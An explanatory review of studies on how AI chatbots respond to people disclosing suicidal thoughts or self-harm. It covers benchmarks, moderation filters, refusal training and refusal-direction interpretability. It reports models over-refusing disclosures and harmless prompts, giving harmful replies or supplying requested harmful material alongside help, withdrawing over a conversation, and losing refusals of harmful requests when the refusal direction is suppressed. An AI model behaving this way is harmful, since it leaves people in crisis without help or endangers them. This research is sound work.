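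Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues drew 2,046 messages from 12 public mental health datasets and used a language model to sort them by type of crisis. It classed 380 as suicidal ideation, 139 as self-harm and 1,231 as no crisis. Five models answered each message three times. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience of mental health problems.

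Average scores were high, from 4.55 to 4.94, partly because six in ten messages showed no crisis. The rare failures are more informative, so the table shows how often each model's replies to messages in the self-harm category received the lowest score.

| Model | Replies scored as harmful, self-harm category |
|---|---|
| grok-4-fast | 17.5% |
| llama-4-scout | 4.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.9% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 1.9% |
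| gpt-5-nano | at most 1.2% |

For suicidal ideation, 6.4% of grok-4-fast's replies were harmful, compared with 0.35% of gpt-5-nano's. These rates cover more than plain disclosures, because the suicidal ideation and self-harm categories also include people asking for dangerous information. Much of the worst output answered those questions.

The judge typically gave the stock replies a 3, in the middle of the scale, and 27% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to suicidal ideation fell in the middle band, far more than for any other model tested. GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI released 13 months later, more often listed helplines by region, suggested simple calming techniques and acknowledged that the person had reached out. Deepseek-v3.2 scored nearly as well with long, factual replies that the researchers found emotionally flat, so the criteria evidently allowed a cold reply to score well if it had the right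 content.

### Withdrawal over a conversation

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) studied how a model responds over a series of messages rather than to a single post. In guided sessions in July 2025, 43 volunteers (40 mental health professionals and three trainees) played fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client had seven statements to make, each about a different known risk factor: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal ideation, past non-suicidal self-injury, a psychiatric hospital stay, a depression diagnosis, hopelessness and a stressful event. The volunteers put each statement in their own words and had to code the model's reply before writing the next statement.

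The researchers coded 829 replies for five things a clinician would expect. Nearly every reply expressed empathy, and nearly every one encouraged the person to seek some kind of support, but only 41% named a specific resource such as a hotline. On the first turn, the model had an estimated 85% chance of naming the risk after a disclosure of past self-injury, but a 27% chance after a disclosure of past suicidal ideation.

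Invitations to keep talking about the problem were the rarest, appearing in only 14% of replies, and they became rarer as the conversation went on. When past self-injury was the seventh thing the client disclosed, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance on the first turn. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to name the risk.

Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and warn that people who came to a chatbot to avoid stigma may experience it as rejection. The pattern is clear for this model, but its cause is unclear because every turn added one risk factor, so the number of disclosures and the length of the conversation rose together. OLMo-2-32b might issue fewer invitations late in any conversation, whatever its subject. A comparison with seven-turn conversations about harmless subjects would have shown whether it does. The study also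 used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, and one person coded each reply.

Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, an earlier comparison of several commercial models, used the same five codes on single messages. It reports that these models also often showed empathy but had gaps in naming the risk, providing resources and continuing the conversation. The gaps are therefore not unique to OLMo, though the decline over seven turns has so far been measured only in that model.

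### Recognizing a crisis and leaving something out

The broadest test of recent models is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which the data company Scale AI published that October. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, of which 299 have one message and nearly all the rest have three. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of criteria for a good reply, and the clinician rewrote the list and weighted each criterion by importance. A criterion might be to name a particular crisis service, or to acknowledge someone's pain without agreeing that their situation is hopeless. Twenty-five models answered each conversation three times, and three LLM judges decided by majority vote which criteria the final reply met.

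The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%, largely because its replies often showed no sign of recognizing that the person was in crisis. The table shows the median for each of the seven areas.

| Area | What the reply should do | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | Not shame or talk down to the person | 98.2% |
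| Harmlessness | Suggest nothing dangerous | 94.5% |
| Compassion | Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% |
| Identification | Recognize the distress and its type | 82.5% |
| Resources | Point to suitable help | 70.3% |
| De-escalation | Offer steps that reduce distress | 46.0% |
| Disclaimers | State that the model is not a clinician | 8.3% |

Models did well at avoiding undesirable behaviors but worse at carrying out the recommended ones. The disclaimer figure matters least, because clinicians gave that item little weight and every list began with one because the instructions to the model that drafted the lists required it.

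The study's headline result is that models missed at least one criterion for resources in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these conversations and found that the model had still pointed the person to some human help in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. Mostly, the models missed criteria by giving general advice where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. The other 5.5% of the sample offered no route to help. If the conversations that met every resource criterion all offered one, the share with none is about 2% of all recognized crises.

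The judges scored only the last reply, so they may have counted some referrals as missing when the user already had one. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had given a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. A user can scroll up to find an earlier hotline number, but the danger may have risen since then, and a counselor would probably repeat the referral.

The 35.3% also leaves out every conversation in which the model failed a recognition criterion. Based on the published counts, this happened in roughly a third of the cases where the measure could apply. In some of those cases the model may have recognized the crisis without saying so, since clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can just act on it. But a model that misses a crisis altogether can't add to the 35.3%, so the figure doesn't measure how many people went without adequate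 help.

Models scored about the same at each level of urgency, averaging 70.5% for people contemplating harm, 70.0% for those planning it and 71.9% for those acting on it. Scores were also similar when the danger was explicit (70.7%) and when it was vague (71.6%). This is a little surprising because other tests found vague cases harder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one by the company mpathic, in which clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns and models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. The difference may arise because DistressBench has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and the lists for vague messages may be easier to meet. Its conversations are also much shorter, which leaves less time for small hints to add up.

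Non-suicidal self-injury had the lowest average of the 23 types of conversation, at 62.8%. Self-harm also had the most harmful replies of any category in the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues. OLMo-2-32b was least likely to invite more conversation after a disclosure of past self-injury, though this difference could be due to chance. The three studies used different models and measures, so their agreement suggests a real weakness. Replies built around suicide hotlines may not suit people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

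### Whether models could have done better

A model might omit a referral because it can't produce a better reply, or because its training favours a different kind of reply. Rein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They showed 22 of the models their own failed replies, each paired with a clinician-edited reply that met the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send, without telling them which was theirs. The models picked the clinician-edited reply only about 10% of the time. When the researchers then stated the missing criterion and asked which reply met it, the models usually answered correctly. In 85% of the failures, by weight, the model could identify the missing step when told about it but did not rate the reply that included it as better.

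When the missing step was a resource, the models' explanations defended leaving it out in 39% of cases. They might sometimes be right, since a clinician who writes a list of criteria may want more in one message than a frightened person can use. The models also partly preferred a familiar style, because they chose an adequate reply written by another model 34% of the time. The exercise makes it likely that these models can tell a complete reply from an incomplete one.

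Length also affects the scores. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. Longer replies are more likely to meet a criterion, and when the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They note that the adjustment may go too far, because including a helpline and a safety plan makes a reply longer.

### Empty replies

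The models sometimes returned an empty final reply, which amounts to a refusal for a person who has just described a crisis. This happened in 7.5% of Claude Fable 5's DistressBench attempts, 1.7% of those by its successor, Fable 5.1, and 0.9% of those by Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Rein and colleagues give good evidence that a filter caused Fable 5's empty replies. These arrived in under three seconds, compared with about 17 for a normal answer, and 46 conversations had them at the same points in all three runs. Two other Claude models, accessed through the same service, answered almost all of the affected conversations. The filter could belong to Anthropic or to that service, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. The 7.5% is an upper limit, because one empty reply made another more likely later in the same conversation.

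The filter responded mostly to agitation. It blanked 34% of attempts at conversations in which someone's distress was escalating and 15% of those about uncontrolled anger, but only one in 120 each for suicidal ideation and suicide planning. The researchers conclude that it was aimed at hostility and missed danger. Their figures complicate this slightly, because across all types of conversation, blanks were far more common when the person was planning harm (17.8%) than when they were only contemplating it (2.4%). The filter may have reacted to some kinds of plans, but not to those labelled as suicide planning.

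*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 mental health conversations it identified in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused three, while the other 18 models refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication or requests from clinicians about patients. All three of Fable 5's concerned diseases such as Alzheimer's. These look like over-refusals, but they provide little evidence of how models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts, because only 19 of the 610 conversations deal with suicide or self-harm.

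Fable 5 therefore refused 0.5% of one set of mental health conversations and left up to 7.5% of another unanswered. A refusal rate depends on the model, the messages and how the model is accessed, so quoting it for the model alone can be badly misleading.

### Whether newer models do better

Developers report that their models have improved. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations, where the older Opus 4.1 had scored 56%. Each company set its own standard for an appropriate response, so their percentages can't be compared with each other or with scores on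 DistressBench, which gives partial credit for each step. The difference between Opus 4.5's scores on single messages and longer conversations is more informative, because the same company tested the same model. DistressBench scores also drop in longer conversations, though by less, from 74.2% to 68.5%, and this may simply be because the criteria for those conversations are harder.

Independent evidence also indicates that the worst replies have become rarer. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. The leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. However, replies increasingly mixed supportive and harmful material, as when a model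 urged someone to seek help but also supplied the harmful material they had asked for. A test that checks only for a hotline number could miss this harm.

Newer versions don't always score higher. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored below an earlier model from the same company on mental health conversations, although the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was small. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 scored below Muse Spark 1.2. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 there only because it gave fewer blank responses, and Fable 5 did slightly better on the conversations that both answered.

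Withdrawal, stock phrases and missing referrals all occur in models that seldom refuse, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that these faults replaced refusal when developers trained it out. Stock replies seem to have declined along with refusals, at least between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the newest models tested rarely omit referrals entirely. Withdrawal over a conversation may be widespread, but it has been measured in only one model, so it is not known whether it is becoming more or less common. Across recent models, the evidence is strongest for incomplete replies, which acknowledge the crisis and sound kind but do too little to help.

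### What judges and role-played users can show

Almost all of these numbers depend on LLM judges, because tens of thousands of replies are too many for clinicians to read. The judges' reliability varies with the question. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians check 75 conversations criterion by criterion. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge panel scored 0.73 against the clinicians, who scored 0.64 against each other. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues instead asked their judge for an overall rating on a five-point scale. It came within one point of a human expert's rating 84% of the time, while two human experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. This is a loose measure of agreement, because one point can separate a mediocre reply from a good one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, showed no obvious favouritism towards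 its own replies, which it gave the lowest average rating of the five models.

People and judges agree most often on whether a reply contains something concrete. The clinicians in DistressBench gave the same verdict on about 90% of the criteria for resources but on only 75% of those for identifying distress. In Judd and colleagues' coding, agreement was also highest on whether a reply names a specific resource and lowest on whether it recognizes the risk. Findings that replies omit hotlines are therefore more reliable than findings that they miss distress. Judges also differ in strictness. When a second panel of entirely different judges rescored DistressBench, scores fell by about 4.5 points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

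Even when each criterion is scored reliably, a high total may not mean a good reply. The clinicians in DistressBench also said whether they would send each reply to the person. By their own scoring, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't send, a small difference in the expected direction. Experts can apparently agree on whether a reply contains a helpline and a question about safety, but these clinicians barely agreed on which replies to send (a kappa of about 0.05).

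The messages in these studies may also differ from what people at risk would tell a chatbot. The Reddit posts were real, but the users who wrote them were addressing other people and might have explained themselves differently to a chatbot. Clinicians playing clients know the signs of risk and may express them more clearly than someone who is at risk. Role play has the major advantage that nobody gets hurt when a model fails. It also allows a fair comparison, because every model responds to the same person.

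That fairness comes from a fixed script. The users in DistressBench can't react to what a model says, and the volunteers in the OLMo study had to move on to the next statement whatever the model had replied. In DistressBench, the second message is the same whether the first reply was warm, a bare hotline number or blank, so the test can't detect when a reply would have made someone leave the chat. Transluce's simulated users can react, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make them more lifelike.

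## Why a model refuses a disclosure

Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal can't tell whether a filter or the main model produced it. The fix depends on which one did, because retraining the model doesn't help if a filter blocked the message before the model received it.

### Moderation filters

A moderation filter is a classifier for content a company wants to catch. OpenAI's filter, which is free for developers, divides self-harm into three categories. The examples in the table are invented.

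| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | A short story in which a character hurts herself |
| Intent | The speaker is harming themselves or intends to | "I've started hurting myself again since Sunday." |
| Instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or directions for doing it | A forum post urging readers to try it |

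These categories don't separate disclosures from requests. Many disclosures that request nothing belong under intent. The instructions category covers text that gives directions, and its definition doesn't mention asking for them, so it suits a model's replies better than users' messages. The writer who lost a job in March and some nights hopes not to wake up describes neither an act nor an intention, and might fall outside the intent category.

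For each category, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the text belongs there. A threshold is the score at which the software acts. If the job-loss post scored 0.4 for intent, an app with a threshold of 0.3 would act on it and an app with a threshold of 0.5 would not. OpenAI's classifier doesn't block anything itself, and the company advises developers to use the scores to inform their own policy instead of blocking automatically. It also warns that thresholds may need resetting when it upgrades the classifier, so an app could start refusing messages it used to answer even though its developer changed nothing.

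OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, measured on public test data in September 2024. This is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves from catching almost nothing to catching everything, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.83 for self-harm intent and 0.67 for self-harm instructions, the second-lowest score of its 13 categories. These scores depend on how common each kind of text is in the test data, so they don't show how many flags would be correct in ordinary traffic, where such messages are much rarer.

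Filters can also catch a model's replies. OpenAI cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Crisis counselors' guidelines call for asking directly about suicide, but a reply that does so contains the words a filter scans for, while a reassurance such as "Things will get better" does not. When an app displays a reply word by word, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so the app has to hold the whole reply until then or risk removing a message the person has already started reading.

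Some filters block by default. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes the filter applied to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud service, which rates self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high and blocks medium and above. The low rating covers personal experiences such as seeking professional help, for example when a bereaved person has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The medium rating covers wishes and personal experiences about suicide, as well as bullying that urges someone to self-harm. Going by these definitions, a message that asks for help is more likely to get through than one that only expresses a wish to be dead. Customers can change the settings. When the filter blocks a message, it sends the app an error naming the category, and the app's developer decides whether the user sees a helpline, an apology or nothing.

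Blocking happens in practice. A filter probably caused Claude Fable 5's empty replies in DistressBench, and *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides a smaller example. It asked models to label 600 Reddit posts by type of crisis, and a filter for prohibited content blocked 14 of the posts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blocked posts may not have disclosed suicidal thoughts, since the benchmark also includes posts about rape and child abuse. The researchers calculated Gemini's accuracy on the other 586 posts. This is reasonable for measuring recognition, but it leaves blocked messages out of a model's score.

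Detecting distress doesn't have to lead to a refusal. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and which, the company said, apply its safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT's newer notes on earlier signs of risk could in principle make it too wary later, but OpenAI found its replies in everyday chats broadly comparable with and without them. That finding doesn't settle whether the notes make ChatGPT more guarded with someone who writes about feeling low again a week later.

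### Why rare messages produce false alarms

False alarms could inflate OpenAI's count of people at risk, and they do more harm when a flag leads a model to refuse. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose an app receives a million messages and 500 of them express suicidal ideation. That share, 0.05%, is what OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in October 2025, and the other numbers in this example are invented. At a low threshold, the filter finds 90% of the 500 but also flags 1% of the other messages. At a middle threshold, it finds 80% and flags 0.1% of the others. At a high threshold, it finds 50% and flags 0.01% of the others.

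| Threshold | Suicidal ideation, flagged | Suicidal ideation, missed | Other messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 50 | about 10,000 | 4% |
| Middle | 400 | 100 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| High | 250 | 250 | about 100 | 71% |

No threshold gives both few misses and few false alarms. The same filter's flags would be correct far more often in an app for people in crisis. If a tenth of the million messages expressed suicidal ideation, the middle threshold would find 80,000 of them and raise about 900 false alarms, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

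The best threshold depends on what a flag does. If it adds a helpline banner, a low threshold may be best, because a false alarm does little harm to a novelist or a worried friend. If it blocks the message, about 10,000 people who were writing about something else get a refusal, along with the 450 who disclosed suicidal ideation. A more accurate filter would refuse fewer novelists, but it would also correctly flag more of the people who disclosed, and they would be refused because of the decision to block flagged messages.

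A filter aimed only at requests for dangerous information avoids that, provided it can tell a request from a disclosure. But its overall error rate is almost no guide to how well it works for people who disclose. Because disclosures share words with the requests it targets, a filter might wrongly flag one disclosure in 20 but only one ordinary message in 100,000. In the million messages above, it would make about 35 mistakes, an error rate of 0.0035%, and 25 of them would affect the 500 people who disclosed.

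### Refusal training

When no filter intervenes, a refusal comes from the main model, which learned to refuse in training. A newly built language model only continues text. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, making it more likely to reply that way. Later, human or automated graders score the model's own replies, rating refusals of harmful requests above compliance, and training reinforces the replies that score well.

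The model has to infer from its training examples what makes a request harmful, and a crude rule may fit them nearly as well as a good one. If almost every example that mentions suicide ends in a refusal, the rule "refuse whenever suicide comes up" fits the data. Only harmless messages about suicide, paired with helpful answers, would contradict this rule.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made Llama models substantially safer. When the researchers deliberately added too many, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

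Röttger and colleagues had built a test for this fault the same year. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 similar-looking harmful ones to check that a model can still refuse. Llama 2, with the system prompt Meta originally recommended, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. The researchers attributed these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Removing the system prompt, which was only a few lines long, reduced full refusals to 14%.

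OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including self-harm. They had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models checked the results. At that time, there seemed to be a trade-off between safety and avoiding over-refusal. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

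Models have since come to refuse fewer harmless messages, at least on this subject. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand benign messages in its suicide and self-harm tests, while responding appropriately to nearly all those with clear risk. Most of the models that Goel and colleagues tested also rarely turned people away. XSTest and OR-Bench couldn't have predicted this result, because their prompts are requests. A model can learn to answer every suspicious-looking question in them and still have no good reply to someone who discloses something without asking for anything.

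Refusals are also harder to count when users disclose something personal. Researchers have often counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, including "sorry". This works tolerably for a question about computer processes, but a kind reply to a disclosure might start with "I'm so sorry you've been carrying this alone", which the search could mistake for a refusal. This is one reason to prefer a judge that reads the whole reply.

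### The refusal direction

Researchers study refusal by looking at a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one pattern in these numbers largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models.

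The pattern, known as the refusal direction, comes from a subtraction. Researchers give the model many harmful instructions and average its internal activity, do the same for harmless instructions, and subtract the second average from the first:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful instructions − average activity on harmless instructions

Suppose each of a model's lists had only two numbers. If harmful instructions average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. On that number, a new message at (4, 7) is much closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, whatever its subject.

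Goel and colleagues built such a direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the few that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then measured where people's posts lay along it and compared the posts a model had refused with those it had engaged with. If the direction reflects only how models handle harmful instructions in general, there is no obvious reason for it to predict which suicidal people's posts a model refuses.

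The score predicted refusals in the two models that refused most. The table gives the AUROC for explicit refusals, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen post that got an engaged response. A score that predicts no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. For example, if three refused posts score 9, 7 and 4 and three posts that got engaged responses score 6, 3 and 2, the refused post scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

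| Posts | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| r/SuicideWatch | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Collection for self-harm detectors | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| X | 0.73 | 0.88 |

For Phi-4-mini, the prediction was clearly weaker when deferrals and generic non-engagement also counted as refusals, with scores of 0.68 to 0.77. The direction seems to predict responses like "I can't help with this" better than empty reassurance. The other four models refused too rarely for much analysis. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.94 on one set of posts, but with only 23 explicit refusals. On the same set, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.49 for refusals of any kind, which is no better than chance, though it had only 20 of them. The direction may therefore have little to do with refusals in some models.

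### What happened without the signal

A pattern can predict refusals without causing them, so Goel and colleagues tested for causation by suppressing the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B while the models wrote their replies. For each model, they used every post it had refused and, where possible, an equal number it had engaged with. The table shows the results for the Reddit posts as percentages of replies.

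| | Phi-4-mini, normal | Phi-4-mini, suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, normal | Llama-3.1-8B, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 19.7 | 0.5 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Any refusal | 35.3 | 18.6 | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| Names the suicide or self-harm risk | 49.8 | 38.4 | 73.7 | 52.6 |
| At least one fault (response risk) | 44.7 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 71.9 |

Suppressing the signal almost eliminated explicit refusals, including on the other two sets of posts. Suppressing a random pattern of the same size had little effect. This is good evidence that the signal helps cause explicit refusals of disclosures in these two models.

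Each model had previously refused half the posts in its Reddit set, but when the researchers ran the unaltered models again, they refused only about 35% of the set. At least 29% of Phi-4-mini's earlier refusals and 32% of Llama's therefore did not recur. Some of the difference may come from the LLM judge, which could classify similar replies differently. But many of these posts seem to be close to the threshold for refusal, and the same person might get an answer by sending the same words again.

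After the suppression, Llama's explicit and softer refusals both disappeared, but only the explicit ones disappeared in Phi-4-mini. Deferrals and generic non-engagement made up about 16% of Phi-4-mini's replies to the Reddit posts before the suppression and about 18% after it.

Response risk also rose in five of the six combinations of model and posts and stayed level in the sixth. Part of the reason may be that a refusal contains little that can be marked as a fault under the rubric, so a real reply in its place has more room for faults. Replacing refusals can't explain the whole increase for Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts. Explicit refusals made up 19.7% of its normal replies, but the share of faulty replies rose by 26.7 percentage points, so some replies that had not been explicit refusals must have become worse too.

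Both models also named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often, on all three sets of posts. Stock refusals may mention suicidal thoughts when they give a hotline number, so removing the refusal would also remove the mention. The signal may instead carry some of the information that a message involves danger. The published percentages fit either explanation. Suppressing the signal is a poor remedy in either case, and it also removes a needed safeguard. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate for plainly harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama's fell from 87% to 2%.

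In another experiment, giving Phi-4-mini the clinicians' response protocol weakened its refusal signal, and it refused only 1.7% of the Reddit posts. When the researchers restored the lost part of the signal, refusals rose to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. The protocol must therefore have improved the replies in some way other than by weakening the refusal signal. The same experiment was inconclusive in Llama, because random changes of the same size reduced refusals about as much and restoring the signal did not bring refusals back.

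### Whether the model mistakes a disclosure for a harmful request

Goel and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't establish that these models misread a suicidal person as someone asking for something harmful. The models usually refused the harmful instructions used to build the direction, so the subtraction doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. A disclosure could score high because the model represents it as a harmful request, or because something about it triggers a refusal without any such classification.

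Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. In an online summary of the paper, they describe measuring the model's activity at the last word of the user's instruction and again at the end of the whole input, after the markers that chat software adds to show that the user's turn has ended. At the last word of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the input, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmless request that the model was about to refuse therefore sat among the harmless requests at the first position and among the refused ones at the second.

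To test for causation, the researchers also asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, with "No" or "Certainly" as the possible answers. Pushing the model's activity towards harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it towards refusal generally didn't. They concluded that the refusal signal doesn't alter the model's assessment of harm.

The second half of this test is weaker evidence than the first. "No" is the correct answer about a harmless instruction, but a model pushed towards refusal words in general might also say "No". The change to "Certainly" is more convincing because such a push would not produce it. A reader of the summary suggested that the result might undercut the claim that this signal controls refusal, because answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes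 what the signal does, and that it may work by directly prompting the words of a refusal.

These findings make it less likely that models simply mistake disclosures for harmful requests. Goel and colleagues took their measurements at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity clustered by whether the model would refuse, not by whether the instruction was harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across subjects, while harmfulness directions varied more. That would explain how a direction built without any text about suicide could predict refusals of people who write about it. But they studied instructions, not people describing their distress. Applying their measure of harmfulness to refused disclosures would be a much more direct test, and the results might differ between models.

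Llama sometimes detected that a person might be in danger and still refused. On the Reddit posts in the suppression experiment, 34.0% of its normal replies were refusals of some kind and 73.7% named the risk of suicide or self-harm. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of its refusals must have named the risk.

### Recognizing self-harm

A model might also refuse because it is bad at telling one sensitive message from another. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) tested how well the internal activity of four small models separates posts about self-harm from other posts. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity at each layer. The posts came from two of the collections that Goel and colleagues used. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on the cleaner collection and 0.70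 to 0.82 on posts from X, which include more jokes and figures of speech. The separation was clearest in the last few layers.

On the posts from X, the probes mostly missed self-harm that people described figuratively or through news and pop culture. Most false alarms were posts by mental health advocates, posts with content warnings, and accounts of someone else's crisis. A filter that relied on this activity could therefore flag someone asking how to support a suicidal sister and miss someone who expresses despair through a song lyric. The comparison posts from X contained no sensitive material, which makes the task easier than separating self-harm from topics such as grief or anger.

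The study also suggests that not every model has a single signal for self-harm. Gemma-3-4B had the most accurate probe on the X posts, but its representations of self-harm posts were the least separated along a single direction. The information seems to be spread across many of the model's internal values. In all four models, the direction that marked self-harm in early layers had little in common with the one in late layers.

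Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't measure refusals, and poor recognition doesn't always come with more refusals. In the crisis-labelling test by Byun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B matched the clinicians' labels exactly on only 50% of posts, compared with 82% for GPT-5, which fits the idea that models with poor recognition refuse more. But Gemma-3-27B matched only 59%, and it almost never refused a disclosure in the tests by Goel and colleagues. Its response risk was high, so a model with poor recognition can apparently answer nearly everyone but answer many of them badly.

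Goel and colleagues also traced which concepts contributed to 20 especially inattentive replies from three very small models. In Gemma-2-2B, concepts related to distress were linked to hedging and negation. In Llama-3.2-1B, concepts related to suicide were linked, through depression, to an apology and the layout of a forum post. Qwen2.5-1.5B seemed to link suicide risk to crisis resources, but a separate template for a supportive letter shaped its replies. The researchers had to trace those replies through a related model. The traces are descriptive and don't prove causes, but they suggest that a small model can detect that someone is suicidal and then produce the kind of text that most often followed such words in its training data.

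## When a disclosure comes with a dangerous request

If someone discloses suicidal thoughts and also asks how to end their life, the case for withholding the answer is strong.

### The argument for withholding

Some information makes a suicide attempt more likely to be fatal. Crises are often brief, so someone who doesn't get the information during one may not want it a week later. A model can't check who is asking, so it has to respond the same way to everyone who sends the same message. If even a few of them are in danger, refusing may save a life, though it slightly inconveniences the rest.

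Information about suicide methods matters because some are many times more likely to kill than others, and a person in crisis may not know which. Some of the best evidence that such information affects behavior comes from research on news coverage. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of suicides following media reports of a celebrity's suicide, and found that deaths by the same method rose by about 30% when the reports named it. Some of those people may have been copying someone they admired without learning anything new, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a chatbot's answer.

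Suicidal thoughts can last for years, but the period when someone is about to act tends to pass quickly. Many survivors report a short gap between thinking of suicide and attempting it, though they may have acted more impulsively than those who died.

There is good evidence that delay saves lives, at least when something physical causes the delay. Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one public site. An average of 26 years later, about 94% were alive or had died of natural causes. Many people also don't switch to another place or means, though they could. Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of well-known suicide sites and found that deaths there fell by 86% after the authorities restricted access. Deaths by the same means at nearby sites rose by 44%, but far fewer people had died at those sites before, and the total across the cities still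 fell by 28%.

A withheld answer is a much weaker obstacle than a locked door, because the person can search online. This is the best objection to the argument, but withholding the answer may still help. Searching takes time, and a few minutes can matter to someone whose crisis is short. A chatbot can also fit its answer to the person's circumstances and handle follow-up questions, which a web page can't do. But the studies of physical access don't show how many lives a withheld answer saves, and the number could be small.

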